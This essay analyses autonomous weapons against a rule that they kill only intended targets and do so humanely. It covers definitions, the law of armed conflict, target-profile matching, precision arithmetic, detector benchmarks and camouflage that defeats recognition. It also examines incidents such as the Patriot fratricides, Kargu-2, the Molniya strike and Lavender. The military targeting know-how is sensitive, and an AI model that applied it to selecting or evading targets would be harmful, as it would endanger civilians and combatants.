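# Constraining autonomous weapons to kill only intended targets, and to do so humanely

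## What does the rule ask of an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Simple examples include naval mines that explode on contact, which states first agreed to limit in 1907, and ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Armed forces are now extending autonomy to more kinds of target and more situations, often with the help of artificial intelligence. The prospect of machines that select people to kill has led to a long argument over whether to ban or regulate them.

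In *I, Warbot*, the strategist Kenneth Payne (2021) favours regulating autonomous weapons, which he thinks are too useful for states to outlaw, and proposes three rules for "warbots". The first, as Salisbury (2021) quotes it in *Warbots*, a review of the book, is that a warbot "should only kill those I want it to", and should do so "as humanely as possible". The other two require a warbot to understand its user's intentions and work creatively towards them, and to protect the humans on its own side, sacrificing itself if necessary, but not at the expense of the mission.

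The reviewer Andy Hedgecock reports that Payne started from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The other two require it to obey human orders and protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with a higher law. A weapon cannot work under these laws. The Brookings Institution essay *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* gives the example of the Reaper drone, which is armed with Hellfire missiles in order to harm people. An army also does not want its robots to obey every human, including the enemy, or to value their own survival, since it often buys them to be expendable. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), Payne likewise distinguished weapons from medical software and driverless cars because the goal in war is to take life.

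Payne's first rule replaces the ban on harm with two conditions. The weapon must hit only its intended targets, and it must cause them no needless suffering. A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other, for example by killing the wrong person instantly or by burning an intended target slowly.

The rule depends on what the user wants, and Payne told the Carnegie Council that "we don't always know precisely what we want them to do". After a user gives the machine its instructions and sends it off, the battle changes, and so do the user's wishes. Users also pass on assumptions and biases they have never examined. Commanders have always faced some of these problems when they give subordinates discretion, but they can imagine how another person will react to a surprise. Payne thinks the problem is far worse with a machine, because that kind of empathy is little help in predicting what it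 will do.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The best-known national definition comes from a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. Under that directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. To engage a target is to apply force to it. The reissued directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the substance of that wording. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

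The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, starts from the same two functions in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) and explains how the weapon selects a target. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is a general description of the type of target it is meant to hit. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, so the category includes mines and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something fits the profile. Human operators watch almost all the autonomous weapons now in use, with the obvious exception of mines, and can step in. The supervised weapons still count as autonomous because they fire without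 the operator's approval.

A remotely operated drone falls outside both definitions because a person picks each target. Ethics & International Affairs (2016) drew that contrast when introducing an *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The ICRC also excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, as well as decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people but do not apply force themselves.

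Decision-support systems are the hardest to separate from autonomous weapons. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne gives the example of an F-35 pilot who pulls the trigger but knows about the target only what the aircraft's software has assembled and passed on. CSIS goes further and treats the whole chain of software as a weapon system in its own right, from combining sensor feeds to selecting targets and deciding when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead favours tighter categories, and warns that people who use the existing ones interchangeably risk dangerous oversights when they deploy the weapons.

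When software only recommends targets, a person can still look at the particular target before anyone fires and ask whether it is the one they want. The ICRC points out that users of an autonomous weapon do not choose which person or object will trigger a strike. They probably will not know which one it will be, and they will not know exactly when or where the strike will happen. "Those I want it to" in Payne's rule must then mean things of a certain kind, within a certain area and time, rather than a list of individuals. The target profile is a rough description, in sensor readings, of what the user wants hit.

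### Intended, authorised and lawful targets

Payne's wording covers only the target the user intends to hit, but that target must also be authorised and lawful. Orders and rules of engagement, the instructions on when and against whom a force may fight, determine which targets are authorised. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, determines which are lawful. American policy treats these as separate requirements. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone who authorises or operates these weapons must follow both the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

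A case from the ICRC, with a few details added, shows how they differ. An army requisitions a civilian lorry to carry soldiers to the front. The opposing commander wants to destroy the lorry and activates a weapon whose target profile fits that model.

- While the lorry carries troops it is a lawful target. Suppose, though, that it is still on the far side of a river which the commander's rules of engagement put off limits. It is then intended and lawful, but not authorised.
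- Once it has crossed the river with the soldiers aboard, it is all three.
- An hour later the soldiers have climbed down and the driver is heading home with a family in the back. The commander, who has no idea, still wants the lorry hit, and the orders still allow it. It is no longer a lawful target.
- A second lorry of the same model, full of people fleeing the fighting, has never carried a soldier. Nobody wanted it hit, but it fits the profile as well as the first one does.

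A profile built on the outline of the vehicle would register no difference among the four.

A user may also intend an unlawful killing, such as the killing of prisoners. A machine that carried it out would satisfy Payne's words about killing only those its user wants killed, though a human subordinate would have a duty to refuse the order. Payne plainly does not mean to permit this, and spoke to the Carnegie Council of machines taking lives "under the appropriate circumstances". The sensible reading of the rule is that a target must be intended, authorised and lawful at the moment of the strike.

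### The law behind the two demands

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but the ICRC considers the rules below to be customary law too, which also binds states that didn't join the treaty.

The central rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Article 48). An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time (Article 52(2)). A tank is a military objective by nature and remains one over time, whereas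 the lorry was one by use and only during its journey. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may be one by purpose, so somebody has to judge what the enemy intends. If there is doubt, the parties must presume that a person, or an object that normally serves civilians, is civilian (Articles 50(1) and 52(3)).

People can also gain and lose protection. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether they are taking part can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps this protection if the theft is for personal gain but loses it if the theft is meant to help the other side, and a camera would record the same theft in either case. Combatants become protected when they are hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness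 (Article 41), which can happen within seconds.

Even a strike on a lawful target may be illegal because of who is nearby. The rule of proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test is based on what a person could reasonably foresee before the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The law therefore permits some deaths that the attacker foresees but does not want. Payne's rule, taken literally, is stricter on this point, because a warbot that kills only those its user wants killed would kill no bystanders.

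Article 57 adds precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning where circumstances permit and, when several objectives would bring a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking these precautions. If another available weapon would let a person check the target or warn the residents, the law may require the attacker to use it.

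The demand for humane killing has a weaker legal basis. Article 35 prohibits weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury to combatants beyond what the military purpose requires. On its face, this requires much less than killing "as humanely as possible", because it bans certain weapons but does not oblige an attacker to choose the most humane of those still permitted.

### Who has to comply

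All of these duties bind people and states, so an autonomous weapon can no more break the law than a rifle can. Article 57(2) is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for the result, whatever technical tasks they leave to a machine. Asking whether a robot could comply with the laws of war is shorthand that obscures the real dispute, which is whether the person who activates the weapon can still do what the law requires of them.

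The main difficulty is that the user of an autonomous weapon has to make the legal judgement at activation, perhaps hours before the strike and without knowing what will trigger it, whereas a soldier with a rifle can look again just before firing. The ICRC concludes from this that the attack begins at activation, and that the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about this, and even questions that seem basic remain open, such as whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five. If the ICRC is right, users can meet their duties only by tightly limiting the kinds of target, the area and the duration, and it wants a treaty that requires these limits.

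Payne has little faith in treaties, and is also unsure that responsibility can rest with the tactical commander, where the law now puts it. He told the Carnegie Council that the commander is no expert in deep learning, and takes the weapon out of its box, follows the instructions and sends it into battle. If the weapon then does something unexpected, Payne suspects that responsibility lies more with the company that made it and the government that fielded it. The ICRC does not excuse the commander, because it holds that activating a weapon whose effects one cannot understand, predict and explain is equivalent to firing blind, and that a commander who does so has already launched an indiscriminate attack.

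## How does an autonomous weapon pick out its target?

Whether an autonomous weapon kills only the people its user wants killed depends on how well its target profile describes them, what its sensors can measure, and how close a match the user requires.

People do much of the choosing before launch. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) describes how this works under NATO's targeting procedure. Staff look for candidate targets, build a file on each one, test the intelligence behind it, and check that an attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement. A commander then approves a ranked list. Just before firing, someone must confirm that the object in view is the one on the list, a step NATO calls positive identification. Sari finds that armed forces now use software at every stage, but no existing system runs the whole procedure. A weapon in flight has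 far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters, so it does only the last part of the procedure.

That part runs in a fixed order:

1. People choose a category of target, such as one type of armoured vehicle, and an area and period in which the weapon may look for it. They decide in advance that things in this category are lawful to attack.
2. Developers turn the category into a target profile.
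3. The weapon searches the area with its sensors.
4. Software scores how closely each thing it detects fits the profile.
5. If the score passes a threshold that people set beforehand, the weapon treats the thing as a target. If several things pass, it may have to rank them.
6. The weapon tracks the one it has selected, may check the match again, and strikes.

### Fixed signatures and learned classes

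The simplest profiles are fixed signatures, which people specify as measurements. The controller of the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, specifies in advance the parameters that an incoming object must meet, and few harmless things at sea fly fast and straight at a warship. During an engagement, Phalanx searches, detects, assesses the threat, tracks, fires and checks the result without any input from its operator. It entered service in 1980, and Sari counts more than twenty other states that have adopted it.

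Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries, looks for air-defence radars. It flies to an area chosen before launch, circles there, and compares any radar emission it detects with stored signatures of known hostile systems. When one matches, it dives onto the source, but it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Its users don't need to know beforehand where the radars are. Sari thinks this delegates little to the weapon, because the emission that triggers the strike is also the feature that makes the object a hostile radar. An operator who has decided that such radars are military objectives has settled most of the legal question.

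A fixed signature includes only what the sensor measures. A radar emission does not show who is standing next to the antenna or whether the crew is trying to surrender. A weapon that homes on emissions also cannot find a target that transmits nothing, such as a lorry full of soldiers. The ICRC notes that a profile can instead use the heat a vehicle gives off (its infrared signature) or the way it reflects radar (its radar signature).

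Developers can also train software on example images to tell one class of object from others. Rafael, another Israeli manufacturer, offers this kind of recognition on its SPICE-250 guided bomb. According to the company, the weapon learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike and matches them to its camera images during the approach. In standard use, the operator still assigns each bomb a particular target, so it does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. Rafael has said that the user's own rules must determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and that automatic selection of a second target might be added later.

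A learned class can cover things that couldn't be defined by a few measurements, such as a tank seen from any side and half behind a hedge. It relies on whatever visual features separated tanks from other objects in the training images. Sari calls these features proxies for the ones that matter in law, and the weapon is only as reliable as the proxy. Hull and barrel are a good proxy for "tank". The proxy for "fighter" might be a rifle or a way of moving, which hunters and police officers share. Because nobody wrote the features down, the user may not know what they are. Moyes (2019), in an outline for regulation, proposed banning weapons whose machine-learned profiles leave commanders ignorant of what triggers force.

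The matching also bears on the legal duty to verify targets. Sari breaks that duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one the classification covers. With either kind of profile, people do the legal classification before launch and the weapon does much of the rest. The ICRC holds that users must complete their legal assessment when they activate the weapon. Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific object before the weapon has found one, so the duty must continue after launch. If that is right, the software's error rates partly determine whether the attacker has met that duty.

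### Good aim and correct identification

People often call a weapon precise when it lands where its user aimed it. The ICRC distinguishes this accuracy from reliability in selecting the target. A person chooses the target of a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates, and the missile can land exactly on a house that an intelligence officer mistook for a headquarters. With an autonomous weapon, the error can occur in the weapon's own software, which might misclassify a tractor as a gun carrier and steer the warhead into the driver's cab. More accurate guidance may spare people nearby, but it makes a hit on the wrongly selected person more certain.

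Engineers who work on recognition use "precision" in another sense, and the rest of this section follows them. Three measures matter:

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real targets that the system marks.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks.
- Precision is the share of marked things that really are targets.

Some studies report failure rates instead. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), for example, uses the false negative rate, which is missed targets divided by all targets, and the false discovery rate, which is wrong marks divided by all marks, or one minus precision. Payne's demand that a warbot kill only those its user wants killed mainly requires high precision, so a weapon that misses half its targets can still meet it.

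### Why a low error rate can still mean many wrong targets

A hypothetical weapon scans 1,000 people, 20 of whom are targets. With a detection rate of 95%, it marks 19 of the targets, and with a false positive rate of 2%, it also marks about 20 of the other 980 people. Its precision is therefore about 49%, so if it struck everyone it marked, more than half of the people it hit would not be targets. Its seller could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 98%, because the software classified that share of the 1,000 people correctly.

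Now put the weapon in front of 1,000 people of whom 500 are targets. It marks 475 targets and 10 others, and its precision is about 98%. The software is the same, but there are far fewer non-targets for it to get wrong. In general, if *s* is the share of targets among the things observed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate,

precision = (*d* × *s*) ÷ (*d* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)).

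When targets are rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. The developers would have to cut that rate from 2% to about 0.1% to raise precision to 95% in the crowd with 20 targets, at the same detection rate.

According to the ICRC, armed forces today generally use these weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present or where barriers keep them out. The arithmetic helps explain this practice, because almost everything that fits the profile in such a place is a target. A precision figure measured there would not hold in a town, even if every component worked just as well.

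Users can also change the threshold. Lowering it identifies more of the targets but also mistakes more of the other people for targets. The figures below continue the invented example of 20 targets among 1,000 people.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Targets marked | Others marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | about 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
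| High | 70% | 0.2% | 14 | about 2 | 88% |

The high threshold lets six targets escape, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those targets can do. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles has reason to set the threshold low because they must stop every one, whereas an army hunting a few fighters in a crowd has reason to set it very high. Someone has to make this moral and military choice before the weapon is used.

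The law sets no numerical threshold. Sari compares the standards that states apply to their own forces. The United Kingdom gives a possible civilian the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief, held in good faith and based on more than speculation. The Norwegian test, if read as a frequency, would narrowly rule out the middle row of the table. Sari thinks the search for a fixed standard is mistaken, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and on the harm a mistake would do. Soldiers can adjust for both as they go along, but a weapon's threshold stays fixed unless developers have found a way to build in the adjustment.

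A score of 0.9 also does not mean there is a 90% chance that the object is a target. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people, and chose for each the score threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms. On the same set of images, the thresholds were 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99. A commander who requires a score of at least 0.9 therefore can't tell how reliable the detections will be until someone measures how often that detector is right at that score.

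### How well does recognition work?

Most public evidence comes from civilian detectors and research tests, and provides little direct information about weapons in service. Most of the tests measure only how well a system detects people or vehicles. A weapon would also have to determine which side they are on and whether the law protects them, which is harder than detecting them.

Height makes detection difficult, since a person seen from 100 metres covers only a few pixels. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two standard detectors performed 30% and 50% worse on aerial pictures than on ground-level ones. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, 2026) reports a precision of 57.4% and a detection rate of 41% for a small detector on a widely used set of drone images. Detection was almost complete in Sarmah's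 own flights, but these were at heights of only 16 to 25 metres.

Light and weather matter at least as much. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, working at a high school with one consumer graphics card, tested three detectors, which found 75% to 89% of people in clear daylight. When they darkened the same pictures to the level of a dim dusk, all three found nobody. On 300 real night-time images, one of them found 2 of 759 people. Darkness accounts for only part of that failure, because the images showed lit city streets and the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes. Retraining on darkened pictures raised detection in the simulated dusk to between 6% and 19%, and the retrained detector found 4 people in the real night images. The code and results are published.

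Detection rates fell to between 15% and 41% in heavy simulated smoke, and to between 5% and 16% in heavy dust. Rain had little effect in one set of pictures but prevented nearly every detection in the other, probably because the simulated streaks there were much longer relative to the people. Glare off water also produced false alarms. In one set of 862 pictures, it raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 and lowered its precision from 97% to 51%.

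Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the output doesn't show when people have been missed, because a picture with nobody marked looks just like a picture of an empty field. If a weapon fails to detect its target in the dark, it has merely failed. But Sari discusses protecting civilians by programming the weapon to break off its attack when it detects them near the target, and a weapon that can't detect them will continue the attack.

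Thermal cameras do not need daylight. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained a standard detector on thermal drone images. It found 54.5% of the people in recordings held back from training, with about one false alarm every seven frames. They also describe an earlier system, by Schedl and colleagues, that found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert. That drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre a second, over people who stayed still and were warmer than their surroundings. Recognition appears to be very good under such tightly controlled conditions.

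In Venkat and Anjali's own colour footage, a walking person was among the detector's 16 strongest detections in up to 92% of frames filmed from 117 metres. A person who kept still in earth-coloured clothes was among them in 0 to 7.5% of frames. Soldiers wear such colours and keep still on purpose, so a weapon with this weakness would detect civilians moving around normally more easily than the fighters it was meant to target.

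### Unfamiliar places and deliberate deception

Detectors also become less reliable outside the surroundings where they were trained and tuned. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds at one location and used the same ones at others, where the standard detector raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as they had allowed for. They had tried to correct such errors by sending the strongest detections to a larger model on the ground. This step raised the detection rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but they could not show that it reduced false alarms.

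Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman. It had achieved 84% recall and nearly 79% precision on a standard test, but on these frames it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

Detectors have similar trouble with military scenes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on an unpublished set of images of people, cars and armoured vehicles, filmed in France and Norway. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. This score combines precision and detection rate over all thresholds and has a maximum of 100%. On a stricter version, which requires the software to draw its box more exactly around the object, no detector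 exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air, while results were around 60% for people who appeared large in the picture.

Part of the shortfall in these figures arose because the software drew boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to someone who only needs to know that the tank is there. More importantly, none of the detectors had been trained on military images, so the test measures how well they perform on unfamiliar scenes, not the best an army could achieve with its own images. Larger models also did better, but they need larger computers, which a small drone has little room to carry.

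In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle, mostly photographed close up from the ground. On an average precision measure, it scored 86.6 for vehicles in the open and 56.8 for vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage materials. The camouflaged vehicles generally remained in plain view, but the camouflage hid the details that distinguish one type from another. The types tested included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, so mistaking one type for another could make a friendly vehicle a target. When the researchers added artificially camouflaged vehicles to the training images, the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, with no loss on vehicles in the open.

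Armies have long hidden vehicles under branches, but researchers now also design patterns specifically to defeat recognition software. In a small physical test in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), every patterned vehicle scored below the detector's threshold. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its patterns significantly reduced the detection of people from drones. The side using the software can retrain it against a known pattern, much as Stein and colleagues did with netting, but the enemy can then change the pattern.

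The ICRC lists deception and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than comparable machines in peacetime. An opponent looks for the conditions in which the weapon fails, whereas bad light and dust affect both sides at random. A good decoy has the features in the target profile, so raising the threshold for a match does little to exclude it. Striking a dummy tank may only waste a munition, but it could kill people if the enemy has parked the dummy beside an occupied house.

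## What has happened when such weapons were used?

Ships' guns and anti-radar munitions have selected their own targets for decades, but armed forces publish very little about what these weapons have hit by mistake. Only a handful of incidents are publicly known, most of them because allied airmen died, a manufacturer spoke publicly or a drone came down in a city.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

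The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies each object on its radar by how it flies. A crew member approves each launch in one mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. In 2004, a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's profile for these missiles was meant to cover the many types in service around the world, and the board thought it was too broad for a war against Iraq. The Tornado also did not respond to the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a fault in the jet's own equipment. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and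 had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A person approved that shot, so it was not strictly autonomous. But the crew had little information except the machine's classification, because the equipment for a data link to their battalion headquarters had not arrived.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, was closer to a fully automatic one. Paul Scharre (2018), a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, describes it in *Army of None*. A battery's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, perhaps because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched two interceptors as soon as they were. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The chain failed at detection, and the people in it didn't realise that the order to ready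 the launchers would make the battery fire.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. But in the war they fought, Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

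### Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020

In 2020, forces of the Libyan government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. According to the panel, the users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data connection to an operator.

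The panel did not say that this was the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone, though many news outlets took it that way. It reported heavy losses among the retreating troops from several kinds of drone together, and did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. It also did not show which mode any particular Kargu-2 was flying in, and an operator can fly one by hand. The head of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes the button.

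A manufacturer has reasons to say this, and the panel may have had evidence that it did not print. Based on what both have published, a Kargu-2 may have killed someone autonomously in Libya, but nobody has shown that one did. Without knowing what the drones selected, we can't tell whether any step in the process failed.

### A Ukrainian trial, about 2024

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a more specific claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said a Ukrainian unit had launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. According to *No Operator and No Communication* (Shpodareva, 2026), the drones in the trial were supposed to fly three to five kilometres to a set stretch of the front, then search for targets and attack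 them, with no link to an operator and no video sent back. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

The unit later sent piloted drones to look at the area. Kokhanovskyy, who was not at the trial, says the autonomous drones had hit a few soldiers and one lorry. The deaths are therefore inferred from what the pilots saw afterwards, and other weapons were also killing people there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the claim as unconfirmed.

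If the description is accurate, the people who planned the trial controlled who was killed mainly by choosing the area. A drone that attacks everything it finds in a zone would also attack a wounded soldier or a villager who had stayed behind. Nothing in the account suggests that a drone hit the wrong target, but the account omits what happened to most of the ten drones. They may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the pilots did not see.

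Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine never used the system more widely. A Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Ukraine Conducted a Test in Which Fully Autonomous Drones Destroyed Russian Soldiers* (2026) said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike, July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone, a small plywood aeroplane with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. The ordinary version needs an operator and a radio link, which Ukrainian forces can detect and jam. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a newer version with no control antenna, which uses a camera and an onboard computer to navigate, search for a target and carry out the final attack. On 3 July 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun to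 use this version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

Three days later, a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, who was 41, and Roman Karpii, who was 48. That evening, the emergency service had so far counted two dead and nine injured, with an eight-year-old boy among the injured, according to Shpodareva's *Russian drone strike on Zaporizhzhia gas station kills two, injures nine* (2026).

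The New York Times reconstructed the strike in August from the accounts of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone towards that particular petrol station but left the software to choose what to hit there. The investigators said the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached its target because it failed to get round a building near the station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that this was an apartment building, and that the drone hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

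Neither the operators nor the software had selected the three people who died. The failure came between selecting a target and striking it. Better recognition would not have helped, because a drone that identified propane tanks perfectly could still have flown into the same wall. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the building or turned away on seeing people, although piloted drones also crash into buildings.

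The human choices that began the attack look worse than the software's part in it. None of the reports mentions any military use of the petrol station that would overcome the legal presumption that it was civilian. The drone was apparently meant to hit the propane tanks, which could have killed more people than the crash did. The drone failed Payne's rule, but its user had sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, where bystanders were very likely to be close enough to be hurt.

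Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, gives the evidence that the drone was autonomous. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. This makes it very unlikely that a pilot was steering by radio, but it does not prove that the drone selected a target, because a drone with no link could also fly to a fixed point on a map and dive.

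Investigators found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage. This small computer, made by the American chip company Nvidia, costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs and said that it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. The module is powerful enough to run recognition software, but it has many other uses. For instance, both armies already use machine vision to keep a drone locked on to a target that an operator has picked.

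The stored data is more telling. Because the modules had no encryption, the investigators could read them, and they reported finding two things:

- Images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course.
- Code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

Only the code relates directly to target selection, and what the public knows about it comes from investigators on one side of the war. Reports differ on which drones the code came from. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said experts had read the module of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says Ukraine analysed chips from drones that had not exploded, while Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The newspaper's reporters photographed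 the modules in two wrecks, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article.

A smaller discrepancy concerns the explosion itself. On the day of the strike, the head of the regional administration said a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there, which doesn't quite fit a crash into a nearby wall. Another drone from the group may have caused that damage, or the first report may have been imprecise.

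On this evidence, the drone almost certainly flew without a pilot, and it probably carried software that could select its own target. It is harder to know what it had selected by the time it hit the wall, because it had no radio link to send back a record and it blew up. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone using autonomous targeting killed civilians. Later cases may be harder to document. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine soon afterwards shot down a Molniya of this type with an extra circuit designed to blow it up when someone opened the cover.

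### Lavender, where people approved the targets

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly used software called Lavender to list people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender was a decision-support system, because officers approved its recommendations and other people carried out the strikes.

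According to those officers, the software scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 of them. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

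Staff drew the sample from people whom the software had already marked, so the 90% measures precision, the share of marked people who were correctly identified. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. One source told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers, and a checker who used the same loose definition of a militant would have counted them as correct.

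The army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The disagreement is mostly about what the officers did. If they checked each name properly, the strikes could have had a lower error rate than the software. If they took 20 seconds and checked only for a man's name or voice, they caught very few of the mistakes, and the result was close to what an autonomous weapon with the same list would have produced. The Tornado case is similar in this respect, except that the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, while the officers in Gaza were under no such time pressure.

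### What the cases show about error rates

An error rate depends on how often a weapon was used as well as how often it went wrong. Only the Russian army could know how often the autonomous Molniya was used, so others cannot tell whether one fatal crash came in five flights or five hundred.

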